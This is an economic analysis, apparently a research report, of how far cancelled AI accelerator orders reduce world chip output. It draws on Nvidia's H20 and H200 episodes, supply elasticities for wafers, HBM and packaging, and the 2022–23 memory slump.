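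Nvidia may also have used some of the freed H20 capacity for H200s, which are also Hopper chips. Its sales of H100s and H200s rose in the quarter after the licence requirement, although most customers were already moving to Blackwell, and then fell again. By Epoch AI's dating, Nvidia added about 315,000 H200s to stock in the third quarter of 2025, while selling roughly 127,000 Hopper chips. If that is right, existing supply commitments probably kept Hopper production going after demand had fallen. But the dating is an assumption, and the link to the H20 is a guess based on the order of events.

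The H20 is a poor guide to what happens after an ordinary cancellation, because buyers outside China could get much better chips. They weren't interested in the H20, but they might have bought 600,000 spare B200s.

### The H200: production stops, and starts again

The H200, one generation behind Blackwell, is a full-strength Hopper chip that any data centre can use. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China, and a January 2026 rule provided for case-by-case licences. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million by January, and Huang said that month that Nvidia had restarted its supply chain to meet the demand. By early March Nvidia had made roughly 250,000 more.

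But a US Commerce Department official said in February that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to Chinese customers, according to a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Nvidia received a licence for small amounts that month, but had earned nothing under it when it published its annual report.

On 5 March the Financial Times, citing two unnamed sources, reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Neither company commented immediately. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026), Nvidia could restore H200 capacity within about three months and meet orders from stock in the meantime. Less than two weeks later, Huang said Nvidia would restart production, after obtaining approvals from China.

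It is unclear what has happened to the chips since then. Nvidia's revenue from customers with headquarters in China was $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, about twice that of a year before. But this includes every product, and the chips may have gone to data centres in other countries. Nvidia's total stock had grown to $31.6 billion by then. All 950,000 H200s would account for only about $3.3 billion of this at production cost, so the total doesn't show whether the company still has them. In November 2026, Nvidia still left revenue from data centre computing in China out of its forecast for the next quarter.

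The March halt comes closest to a direct observation of pass-through in a shortage. IFP's estimates suggest that the memory needed for 100,000 H200s could instead make about 75,000 B200s, because each B200 needs more. When memory is the scarce input, such a switch would leave the world with about 25,000 fewer accelerators, a pass-through of 25%. Measured by processing performance, supply would rise by 70% of what the H200s would have provided, a pass-through of minus 70%.

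Vera Rubin uses a newer type of memory and a newer TSMC process, so these numbers illustrate the March switch rather than measure it. The gain in computing power also depends on the cancelled chip being an old one. When a customer cancels Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia has no better product to make with that capacity. It can at most sell the same chips to someone else, which leaves total computing power unchanged.

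The halt worked out as it did only because OpenAI, Google and others were waiting for Vera Rubin, so the case can't show what would happen if customers for every kind of chip cut back together. It also shows that a manufacturer may build chips for customers who never buy them. Nvidia made 250,000 chips, using inputs that American customers wanted, for a market where it had not yet sold any.

### How real the queue is

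Nvidia's order book is the most often cited evidence of unmet demand. The company reported a backlog of $500 billion for its Blackwell and Rubin chips in October 2025, and in March 2026 Huang expected sales of at least $1 trillion through 2027. These figures come from the seller, and some customers may have ordered more than they need, as chip buyers did during the pandemic.

Refused requests are somewhat better evidence, though they can be inflated in the same way as orders. CNAS reports that TSMC turned down Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests for more capacity. Google reportedly could not secure enough capacity to meet its 2026 production targets, and analysts cut their forecasts of its output from 4 million chips to 3 million. Offers of more money are harder to dismiss, and IFP cites reports that some of TSMC's customers have offered double the usual price.

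Rental prices are the most convincing sign of demand, because customers pay for the hours they reserve and so have little reason to make duplicate reservations. The rent for a chip normally falls as newer models appear, but the median on-demand price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, according to IFP. CNAS found that the older H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier. Nvidia's executives said in February that even Hopper chips, and much of the six-year-old generation before them, were sold out in the cloud.

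Sales of new Hopper chips fell from a peak of 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, when Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock. This is hard to reconcile with a shortage of computing power.

Price doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. An H200 rented out constantly at $4.00 an hour earns about $35,000 a year, and a new one cost roughly $30,000 to $34,000 online. Servers, buildings and electricity add to the cost, and customers with long contracts pay less than the on-demand rate. Even so, buying one looks reasonable at those prices. Two other explanations fit better. Nvidia probably meant to sell much of the stock in China and may not have pushed it elsewhere. Buyers were also short of places to put chips. CNAS says that power for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and a company with a fixed amount of power gets more computing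 from Blackwell chips than from H200s.

A cancelled order for an older or less popular accelerator can leave chips unsold even during a general shortage, because buyers are waiting for particular chips. In 2025, when Nvidia could sell every Blackwell chip it made, AMD found less demand than expected for its MI325X, and its stock of finished goods across all products doubled to $2.2 billion.

Nvidia's support for its customers also raises doubt about whether it has far more orders than chips, since a company in that position shouldn't need to help people buy them. Nvidia has agreed to buy computing capacity that some smaller cloud companies fail to sell, and it has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a data centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use. But it may be doing this to depend less on the largest cloud companies, which are developing their own chips. According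 to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*, Huang reportedly worried in August 2026 about how much wafer capacity and memory Nvidia had promised to buy while those companies were looking for alternatives. If they switch to other accelerators, Nvidia will lose sales, but world demand for accelerators may not fall.

Despite these doubts, the queue for the newest chips in 2026 was very probably long enough to absorb a 10% fall in demand. If demand was growing about as fast as chip sales, such a fall would only have returned it to its level about six weeks earlier, when customers were also waiting. It is less certain that the queue could have absorbed a fall of a third or a half. Nobody outside the companies knows how many orders are duplicates, and in a fall that large many customers would probably discover at the same time that they had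 ordered too much.

### Why these prices don't give a demand elasticity

To look beyond the queue using the formula from the previous section, we would need the elasticity of demand for computing power. We can't derive it from the figures above, and two of the most obvious ways to calculate it give absurd answers.

Epoch AI estimates that the average price of an H100 or H200 fell from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025. Quarterly sales in late 2025 were also far below their peak. Blackwell had arrived by then, and demand for the older chips had fallen at every price. The drop in both price and sales therefore doesn't show that customers want fewer chips when chips get cheaper.

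The hourly price of renting an H200 rose by 25% during 2025, and the amount of computing power in use worldwide grew greatly. Both rose because customers had found more uses for AI.

Nvidia's own prices help even less, because they change slowly. The company has been absorbing higher component costs to honour prices it had already agreed, and expects its gross margin to drop from 74.8% to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027. New prices take effect the following year. The remaining customers may therefore see no price cut in the first months after a cancellation, and whether they take the chips depends on how many they were already waiting for.

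A usable estimate of demand elasticity needs a change in supply unrelated to demand. The stock of H200s could have provided one. Chinese buyers were reportedly offered them at around $27,000, 10–20% below the online price in the United States. If Nvidia had offered all 950,000 to American customers at that price, the number sold would have given a rough measure of how strongly buyers respond to price. But this would have been the elasticity for one ageing model, which is higher than the elasticity for all accelerators. Any demand elasticity used for AI chips over these first months is therefore an assumption, so it is safer to try a range of values.

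## Inputs that AI chips share with other products

The pass-through formula also requires the elasticity of AI chip supply. A factory's total output is a poor guide to this elasticity because the factory can make other products. When AI buyers order less, TSMC can use the wafers for phone processors, and memory makers can produce ordinary memory for laptops and servers. AI chip output then falls while the factories stay full.

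Suppose a factory makes 100 wafers a day, 60 for AI chips and 40 for phones and computers. Demand for AI chips weakens and the price of a wafer falls by 10%. If the elasticity of total supply is 0.1, the factory cuts output by 1%, to 99 wafers. If phone and computer makers have a demand elasticity of 0.5, they buy 5% more, for a total of 42 wafers. That leaves 57 for AI chips, a fall of 5%. Of the three wafers no longer used for AI chips, two go into phones and computers and the factory stops making the third.

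A 10% lower price went with a 5% fall in wafers for AI chips, so AI buyers face a supply elasticity of 0.5, five times that of the factory as a whole. To get the general formula, let a be AI's share of the input, t the elasticity of total supply, and v the demand elasticity of the other users. If the price falls by a fraction x, total output falls by t × x and the other users take an extra v × (1 − a) × x, both as fractions of the total. AI chips lose the sum of these amounts. Dividing by a gives the loss as a fraction of what AI chips used before, and dividing by x gives the elasticity:

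Supply elasticity for AI buyers = (t + v × (1 − a)) / a

If AI chips use all of an input, the formula gives t, because there are no other buyers to take what AI buyers give up. If AI chips use very little of it, the elasticity is high, because a small change in what other buyers purchase is large relative to the amount AI chips use.

### AI's share of each input

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 and over 90% of its HBM by value. Their AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic, meaning wafers from the 3- to 5-nanometre processes.

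According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the remainder includes inventory, idle capacity, errors and chips from companies outside the estimate. Some of these companies, such as Apple and Qualcomm, mainly make other products, but Meta and Microsoft design AI chips. In the last quarter of 2024, the remainder for HBM rose to about 38%, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before US export controls. AI's share of HBM and packaging is therefore probably higher than the four designers' share.

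The estimates for 2026 and 2027 cover only TSMC's 3-nanometre process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates AI's share of that output at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The table applies the formula to each share, with 0.1 for total supply and 0.5 for other users' demand.

| Input | AI's share | Supply elasticity for AI buyers | Part of AI's loss that other users take |
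|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm wafers, 2025 | 12% | 4.5 | 81% |
| 3 nm wafers, 2026 | 60% | 0.5 | 67% |
| 3 nm wafers, 2027 | 86% | 0.2 | 41% |
| CoWoS and HBM, 2025 | 90% | 0.17 | 33% |

The first three rows measure different things, so they are not a time series, and AI's share of advanced logic did not rise from 12% to 60% in a year. The 12% covers several processes, including the 4- and 5-nanometre ones on which TSMC made most AI chips in 2025. The 60% covers only the 3-nanometre process, to which Nvidia, Google and Amazon were moving their newest designs. That move would have raised AI's share of 3-nanometre wafers even if the number of AI chips had stayed the same. Chiam and colleagues also count the host processors and networking chips used alongside accelerators in data centres, while Epoch AI counts only the accelerators.

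Which AI share to use depends on how long ago the cancellation happened. In the first months, TSMC can do little except offer the same 3-nanometre lines to other customers, so AI's share of that process applies. Over a year or two, TSMC can convert equipment between processes, so AI's share of the wider group of lines applies, and that share is lower. If AI chips used 40% of all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, for example, their buyers would face an elasticity of 1 instead of 0.5.

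The elasticity of 0.5 for other users is an assumption, and memory prices suggest that it may be too high in the short run. In the first nine months of 2026, Samsung's memory chips sold for about 3.7 times the previous year's average price, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*. Yet in March, Chiam and colleagues expected shipments of consumer devices to fall by only 10–15%. These figures imply an elasticity of roughly 0.1 (calculated with logarithms, because the price change is so large), which would lower the elasticity for AI buyers at a 60% share from 0.5 to 0.23. This evidence is weak, because the forecast came before much of the price rise and device shipments don't reflect any reduction in memory per device.

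Other users can also absorb only a limited number of extra wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phones use 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, and that a quarter of these could make about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. If buyers cancelled that many GPUs and no other AI company wanted the wafers, phone makers would have to use 25% more wafers to keep the production lines full. At a demand elasticity of 0.5, that would require a price cut of about 50%.

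By 2027 a large slump would be still harder to absorb. With AI taking 86% of the process's wafers, halving its demand would free 43 of every 100, and other users would have to increase their share from 14 to 57 to absorb them. TSMC would very probably leave lines idle before it cut the price enough to sell them all. If AI takes 12% of the wafers, halving its demand frees 6 of every 100, and other users can absorb them by taking 7% more.

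These numbers might understate how much phone makers would respond, because a fall in AI demand would also make their memory cheaper. On TSMC's results call in October 2026, C. C. Wei said that higher component prices were holding back consumer markets, according to the Chinese transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). With cheaper memory, phone makers could sell more phones, each of which needs a processor.

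### Combining the inputs

An accelerator needs logic, memory and packaging together, so its supply elasticity depends on all three. Suppose the three inputs cost the same, and AI buyers face a supply elasticity of 4.5 for one and 0.2 for each of the other two. If accelerator output falls by 1%, the use of each input also falls by 1%. This corresponds to a price drop of 0.22% for the elastic input (1/4.5) and 5% for each of the others (1/0.2). The cost of an accelerator falls by the average of these, about 3.4%, so the supply elasticity of accelerators is about 0.29 (1/3.4).

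In general, with cost shares k that add up to 1:

1 / elasticity of the chip = k₁ / s₁ + k₂ / s₂ + k₃ / s₃

The ordinary average of the three elasticities is 1.6, which is far too high. With a demand elasticity of 1, it would put pass-through at 62% instead of the correct 23%. A single scarce input is enough to keep pass-through low. If packaging became as plentiful as logic in this example and only memory stayed at 0.2, the combined elasticity would rise to 0.55 and pass-through to 35%.

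The scarce inputs also tend to become a larger share of the cost, because their prices rise the most. TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise by a further 121% in 2027, according to *Nvidia всё же не будет экономить* (2026). If HBM began as a third of the cost and other prices stayed the same, its share would grow to a little over half. This lowers the combined elasticity from 0.29 to 0.26 when both scarce inputs have an elasticity of 0.2.

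The calculation so far assumes that an accelerator's price equals the sum of its input costs, but at Nvidia's gross margin of 72%, costs are only 28% of the price. If Nvidia kept the same percentage margin when costs fell, the elasticity of 0.29 would also hold for its customers. If it kept the same dollar margin per chip, a 3.4% fall in costs would lower the price by only about 1%. Customers would then face an elasticity of about 1, and pass-through would be around a half.

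Nvidia's recent behaviour looks more like the second case, since it has let its percentage margin fall as costs rose. But it was also honouring prices it had already agreed, so this is weak evidence of what it would do in a slump. An estimate of pass-through based on input costs alone could be too low by a factor of two, and the uncertainty comes as much from Nvidia's pricing as from the factories.

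### How far production lines can switch

The shared-input formula assumes that a supplier can convert one customer's inputs into another's. IFP distinguishes two ways that chips compete for inputs, which differ mainly in how long this conversion takes.

*Unit rivalry* means two chips use the same part. For example, Nvidia can move memory stacks between the H200 and the B200. Google's TPUv7 uses the same kind of stack, eight-layer HBM3e (the generation of HBM before HBM4), so it competes for that supply too.

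*Capacity rivalry* means two chips use different parts, but suppliers make those parts largely on the same equipment. IFP sets the threshold at about 70%. Memory makers typically negotiate volumes with customers 6 to 12 months ahead, so a lasting change in demand will affect the rival chip, but a short run of orders may never do so.

TSMC's advanced processes share 85–90% of their tools. The processes for Hopper and Blackwell chips belong to the same 5-nanometre family and differ mostly in settings such as temperature and pressure, so TSMC can reassign these lines without replacing the main machines. Converting a line from the 5-nanometre family to the 3-nanometre process takes more work, because some steps need the 10–15% of tools that the processes don't share. TSMC is nevertheless converting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to 3-nanometre production and moving capacity between its 7-, 5-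 and 3-nanometre lines, as Wei explains in the transcript from 张.

A fall in demand for older AI chips can therefore increase the supply of newer ones, after a delay. Conversely, IFP warns that continued H200 production could slow this conversion and leave less 3-nanometre capacity for newer chips.

Reassigning a line to phones also requires a phone processor designed for the line's process. Some phone makers were already planning to move to the 2-nanometre process, and Chiam and colleagues think the shortage of 3-nanometre wafers is speeding up the move. If AI demand fell in 2027, fewer phone designs might be ready to use the freed 3-nanometre lines. CoWoS packaging capacity is even harder to shift to consumer goods because ordinary phones and laptops don't need it, though server processors and networking chips can use some.

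### Ordinary memory instead of HBM

Memory makers build HBM from DRAM, the working memory found in almost every computer and phone. According to Chiam and colleagues, a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and the ratio could approach four with HBM4, the newest type. This is presumably partly because stacking the DRAM chips requires extra space and steps.

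Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). If buyers cancelled 100,000 of them, memory makers could use all the freed wafers to produce roughly 86 to 115 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 5 to 7 million laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

AI's share of memory also depends on whether it is measured in bits or wafers. The estimates by Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM accounts for about 9% of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits. Because HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, it takes roughly 22–28% of DRAM wafers. With a share of 25%, the formula gives an elasticity of 1.9 for AI buyers, compared with 0.17 if finished HBM stacks are treated as a separate market. The lower figure suits the first few months, and the higher one suits a period long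 enough for memory makers to start wafers for different products.

Even 25% understates AI's use of DRAM, because AI servers also contain ordinary memory. In Vera Rubin racks, each host processor has 1,536 gigabytes of it and works with two GPUs, so cancelling one GPU frees 768 gigabytes of ordinary memory in addition to the GPU's HBM.

Cutting HBM production is easier than raising it. IFP explains that makers turn DRAM wafers into HBM by etching vertical channels through the chips, filling them with copper, thinning the chips, and bonding them into a stack. To make less HBM, a company can leave the equipment for these extra steps idle and make ordinary memory instead. Making more requires additional machines, and SK Hynix gets nearly all of its bonding machines from a single supplier, Hanmi. HBM supply therefore responds more to a fall in price than to a rise, as supply does in whole industries.

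Memory makers also had a financial reason to switch from HBM to ordinary DRAM in 2026. HBM used to be clearly more profitable, but by March the margins on ordinary DRAM had approached or passed those on existing HBM contracts, according to Chiam and colleagues. A memory maker released from an HBM order could have earned as much from server memory, even with AI companies waiting for HBM. This weakens the earlier assumption that a queue of AI buyers keeps pass-through at zero, because the next customer for a wafer might not be an AI chip designer.

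The incentive should be smaller in 2027. On its October results call, SK Hynix said it had agreed HBM volumes and prices for that year with its main customers, and that it expected the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow considerably (Chinese transcript in 董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). AI chip designers can also offer more for HBM when it is short. After a cancellation, some memory would probably still go to other products, but most should go to other AI chips for as long as the queue lasts.

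Designers can also change the amount of memory in each accelerator, which breaks the assumption of fixed proportions. A GPU with eight stacks of HBM needs 96 memory dies if each stack has 12 layers, and 64 if each has 8. The dies for 100,000 GPUs of the first kind are enough for 150,000 of the second. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) described such a change for a forthcoming Nvidia chip. According to a later report, most Rubin products will keep 12 layers, so the change may affect only part of the range. SK Hynix has confirmed that some customers are choosing fewer layers to build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory.

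If demand fell, designers could reverse the change by going back from 8 layers to 12, which would put the same number of memory dies in a third fewer GPUs. Accelerator output could fall this way without reducing memory production or sending any memory to phones or laptops. Computing power would fall by less than a third, because each GPU would have more memory to work with.

### Which input is scarce in late 2026

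Sources disagree about which input limits AI chip output, partly because the limiting input has changed. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and HBM were the main limits in 2025, because AI chips used nearly all of both and little of the advanced logic. The shared-input formula supports that reasoning. AI designers used only 12% of advanced logic wafers, so they could get more by outbidding phone makers, but they already used 90% of the HBM and had few other buyers to outbid.

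In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues judged that wafers had become the main limit and that packaging was easing. They noted that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its 3-nanometre lines could supply with wafers. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reported that those lines could make 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in June, which was still short of demand. In September, Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) still described 3-nanometre capacity, 2-nanometre capacity and CoWoS packaging as scarce.

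Some recent evidence suggests that packaging is again a serious constraint. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites unconfirmed reports that TSMC is considering raising CoWoS prices by as much as 20%. Testing is also slow. A Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper chip, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

Designers have partial alternatives to CoWoS, such as Intel's EMIB-T. Orders for EMIB-T were growing in July, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC's finance chief has promised sufficient CoWoS capacity, though TSMC, as the supplier, has an obvious reason to promise that.

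The case for memory is stronger. SK Hynix said in October that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. Samsung had sold all its HBM for 2027 and was still receiving requests for more, according to The Indian Express' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns*. SK Hynix's claim to be sold out through 2029 deserves less weight. The transcript from 董 shows that the claim counts orders still under negotiation, and that long-term contracts cover a little over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

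Prices show the same pattern. Samsung's average memory price has more than tripled, while TechNode reports an expected rise of 15% for 3-nanometre wafers in the second half of 2026. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because TSMC deliberately charges less than some customers would pay.

Changes to the chips themselves are better evidence, because designers don't give up memory without a reason. Some designers have accepted fewer layers per HBM stack. TechRadar reports that Nvidia also cut the listed HBM on its standard eight-GPU Rubin board from 2.3 to 2 terabytes without explaining why. In March, IFP noted that Nvidia was reportedly planning to make 30–40% fewer of certain gaming GPUs to free up memory for AI chips.

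Memory is therefore the most likely limit on the number of AI chips in late 2026, followed closely by 3-nanometre wafers. Packaging is probably third for the industry as a whole, but individual companies can face different shortages. Google, for example, could not get all the packaging it asked for in late 2025.

These differences can delay the reuse of capacity from a cancelled order. Rubin GPUs use HBM4 and a version of CoWoS called CoWoS-L, while Google's TPUv7 uses HBM3e and CoWoS-S. If a customer cancelled Rubin chips and Google wanted the capacity for TPUv7s, the memory makers and TSMC would first have to change what they produce. Some of the capacity could stand idle for months while Google waited for chips.

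## What chipmakers did when demand fell in earlier slumps

If demand falls so far that no other customer wants the freed capacity, chipmakers must cut prices, let inventory grow or idle machines. The AI accelerator market has not yet had such a slump, but the memory market has had many, including a severe one in 2022–23 that hit the three companies that now make nearly all HBM.

### Running cost and full cost

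Chipmakers will produce at a loss for a while because they have already paid for much of what a chip costs. Suppose a memory wafer costs $2,000 to make. The building and machines account for $1,000 of this. The other $1,000 is the running cost, which covers materials, power and other expenses the company avoids if it doesn't make the wafer.

| Price of a wafer | Result if the company makes it | Result if it does not |
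|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $500 profit | $1,000 loss |
| $1,500 | $500 loss | $1,000 loss |
| $900 | $1,100 loss | $1,000 loss |

At $1,500 a wafer, the company loses money, but it would lose more by stopping production. It has no reason to buy new machines, however, because it can still avoid that expense. A falling wafer price should therefore stop expansion well before it stops production.

Micron's accounts show the size of both kinds of cost. According to Micron's *Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30% in both DRAM and NAND* (2023), it had a net loss of $4.4 billion in the nine months to 1 June 2023, but its operations still brought in $1.3 billion in cash. The goods it sold cost about $11 billion, excluding write-downs of stock. Depreciation and amortisation, which spread the cost of past purchases over later years, came to $5.8 billion across the company. Running costs were therefore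 roughly half the cost of the goods and roughly half of Micron's $11.5 billion revenue.

Micron cut the number of wafers it started by almost 30%, although by the reasoning in the table it should have kept its factories full. One reason is that it already had more than seven months of stock, so an extra wafer would have waited a long time for a buyer. Another is that a large producer's output affects the price of everything it sells. Suppose a company with a quarter of the market raises its output by 4%, which adds 1% to world output and lowers the price by 2%. Its revenue rises by about 2%. If its running costs are half of revenue and rise by 4% with output, they increase by the same amount of money, and the company gains nothing.

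A chip designer with high margins has much more room to cut prices. If Nvidia halved its prices, its gross margin would fall from 72% to 44%, close to the 46% that Micron earned in fiscal 2022, a year of record revenue. Whether Nvidia would want to cut that far depends on how many more chips it could sell.

### The memory slump of 2022–23

The slump began in mid-2022, when people bought fewer computers and phones. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022) put the year's decline at 10% for smartphones and in the high teens for PCs. Micron's DRAM shipments fell much further, by about a third in two quarters, because its customers were also using up the memory they had in stock.

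When chip buyers hold stock, a fall in their use of chips can cause a larger fall in their purchases. For example, a phone maker might use 100 memory chips a month and keep three months' supply, or 300. If its use falls to 90 a month, it will want a stock of only 270. Over the next quarter it will use 270 chips and take 30 of them from stock, so it will buy 240 instead of 300. Its use has fallen 10%, but its purchases fall 20% until its stock reaches the new level.

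The table follows Micron through the slump, using its quarterly remarks to investors from the *Fiscal Q4 2022 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022) to the *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023). Most of the percentages are approximate because Micron gives ranges such as "low teens".

| Quarter | DRAM price | DRAM shipments | Days of stock | Wafer starts, with date of announcement |
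|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2022 | −13% | −10% | 139 | Lower "in select areas" (29 September) |
| September–November 2022 | −22% | −25% | 214 | −20% (16 November) |
| December 2022–February 2023 | −20% | +15% | 235 | −25% (28 March) |
| March–May 2023 | −10% | +10% | 168 after write-downs | Almost −30% (28 June) |
| June–August 2023 | −8% | +15% | – | Still almost −30% |

(The drop from 235 to 168 days is misleading. Write-downs reduce the value of the stock in the accounts, and the comparable figure for the winter quarter is 153, so stocks were still growing in spring 2023.)

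Chipmakers cut prices and their stocks grew before they cut production. Micron's DRAM price had fallen by about a third before the company announced a 20% cut in wafer starts from the June–August quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *Micron Announces Further Actions to Address Market Conditions* (2022). Micron had already reduced its investment plans on 29 September 2022, when it lowered planned capital spending for the coming year by more than 30%, to about $8 billion, and planned spending on factory equipment by nearly 50%. In December it lowered the total again, to $7–7.5 billion.

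SK Hynix (2022) announced on 26 October that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half and gradually make fewer of its less profitable products, though it did not say how many fewer. Samsung waited longest, announcing a cut in memory production only in April 2023, without giving a percentage. Waiting can be profitable, because a company that keeps producing while its competitors cut back benefits from the higher price without giving up any sales. But Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) had already reported in March that factory utilisation was down at every DRAM supplier, so Samsung's output may have begun to fall before its announcement.

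Micron cut its investment plans before it cut wafer starts, but the wafer cuts affected output sooner. It expected its November 2022 wafer cut to take full effect from March 2023, about nine months after the slump began, because wafers already in the factory still had to be finished. Its equipment cuts were aimed at output in 2023 and 2024. An analyst in a news report reproduced by Yole Group expected SK Hynix's investment cut to take around six months to affect output.

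Prices kept falling after chipmakers cut output. In the winter quarter, Micron wrote down its inventory by $1.4 billion because it expected to sell the chips for less than they had cost to make. TechPowerUp reported that SK Hynix had its first quarterly operating loss in ten years at the end of 2022. In September 2023, ten months after its first large wafer cut, Micron judged that prices had reached their lowest point.

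### How much output fell for a given fall in price

Between spring 2022 and summer 2023, Micron's DRAM price fell by about 55%. In summer 2023 its shipments were back to roughly their level before the slump, even though it was starting almost 30% fewer wafers. Some of the chips came from stock, and newer processes put more memory on each wafer, so shipments alone did not reflect the cut in production.

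Micron's estimates for the whole industry give a better idea of production. Micron put long-term growth in DRAM demand at around 15% a year. Purchases grew by only about 4% in 2022 and 5% in 2023. Production grew at close to the long-term rate in 2022 and then shrank slightly in 2023. The table sets 2021 at 100 and treats production in 2023 as unchanged from 2022.

| World DRAM, measured in bits | 2022 | 2023 |
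|---|---|---|
| Long-term trend | 115 | 132 |
| Purchases | 104 | 109 |
| Production | 115 | 115 |

In 2022, purchases were 11 units below the trend and production had barely reacted. In 2023, purchases were 23 units below the trend and production was 17 below, a pass-through of about 75%. At the old price, pass-through would have been lower, because some customers bought more memory as it got cheaper, which narrowed the gap in purchases. Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) mentions customers who bought extra memory before prices could recover, so part of what they bought in 2023 went into their own stocks.

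Production in 2023 was about 13% below the trend, while Micron's price had roughly halved. This gives a supply elasticity of about 0.2, calculated with logarithms as for the large price changes in the previous section. Memory usually gets cheaper each year as the cost per bit falls, and if the price would have dropped by a fifth anyway, the elasticity is about 0.3. Micron's wafer starts give a higher figure, 0.5, because they fell further than the industry's output of bits.

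None of these is a clean measure of elasticity. The result depends heavily on the quarter chosen, because by November 2022 the price had fallen by a third while factories were still finishing wafers started before the cut. Micron was also responding to its inventory and to the prices it expected, and it reduced wafer starts again in 2023 just as the market was beginning to stabilise. It also set its output partly by watching competitors, and said it wanted to keep its market share constant, which is different from producing a certain amount at each price.

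Pass-through can also be high when the supply elasticity is low, because it depends only on the ratio of the supply elasticity to the demand elasticity. With a supply elasticity of 0.2 and a demand elasticity of 1, the formula gives 17%. The 2026 price rise suggested that the short-run demand elasticity for memory might be as low as 0.1, which would raise pass-through to 67%. Low elasticities of both supply and demand would fit 2023, when the price halved and production still fell well below its trend.

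### Graphics cards after the cryptocurrency booms

Nvidia has had two smaller slumps, both in its gaming business. Cryptocurrency miners had been buying its graphics cards in large numbers and stopped when mining became less profitable.

In November 2018 Nvidia disclosed that retailers and card makers were holding too many mid-range graphics cards. It shipped almost none of those models until the stock had sold, and its gaming revenue fell by nearly half in one quarter. In August 2022 it took charges of about $1.3 billion, mostly for excess stock and purchase commitments, after gaming revenue had fallen by 44% in a quarter. Lower demand from cryptocurrency miners was only part of the cause in 2022, because consumers were also buying fewer computers, and Nvidia said it could not determine how much each had contributed.

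In both cases, chips kept arriving after demand fell, and Nvidia and the companies that sell its cards were left with the surplus. Even a designer with high margins can ship less for a quarter or two, because a price cut doesn't help much when retailers are already fully stocked. It may also not want to lower the planned launch price of its next generation.

Miners then sold their used cards, which competed with new ones. The same could happen with AI chips if a large buyer went bankrupt. Suppose a cloud company cancels an order for 100,000 accelerators and sells 50,000 that it already owns. If the used chips are as good as new ones, demand for new chips falls by 150,000. If chipmakers cut production by 75% of that drop, they would make 112,500 fewer chips, which is more than the cancelled order.

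Analysts disagree about how likely a flood of used accelerators is. In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein disputes that AI chips are worthless after three years and says older ones still earn good money. In late 2025, OpenAI was still using Nvidia chips from 2020 to run its models. Owners are less likely to sell chips that stay useful in normal times, but in a slump those chips would reduce production of new ones because they are better substitutes for them.

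### TSMC's milder slowdown

TSMC's customers also ordered less in 2022–23, as phone and computer makers used up their stocks of chips. In October 2022 the company warned that its 7-nanometre lines would no longer run full. It cut its planned investment for that year from $40–44 billion to about $36 billion, then spent about $30 billion in each of the next two years.

TSMC's wafer prices did not collapse as memory prices did, and the company reportedly went ahead with increases for 2023 despite its idle lines. Its gross margin fell from about 62% at the end of 2022 to 54% in mid-2023, while that of Micron, a memory maker, fell from 47% to minus 31% in three quarters.

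The difference comes from what the two companies sell. Memory chips are largely standard products, so a maker can produce them before it has a buyer, store them, and sell them to almost anyone. Customers can also switch easily to a cheaper supplier. TSMC makes processors to other companies' designs, so it can't sensibly build a stock of them without an order. Because a customer would need many months to redesign a chip for another foundry, a lower price would win TSMC few new orders in the short run, and it has little reason to offer one. When no other customers are waiting for capacity, a cancelled wafer order is therefore more likely to idle machines at TSMC than at a memory maker, and to do so sooner.

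### From the investment cuts to the shortage of 2026

A slump can also reduce production years after demand has recovered. CNAS argues that the caution of TSMC and the memory makers, which invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, "directly contributed" to the 2026 shortage. The timing fits, because a factory that a company decided not to build in 2023 would have started producing between 2025 and 2027.

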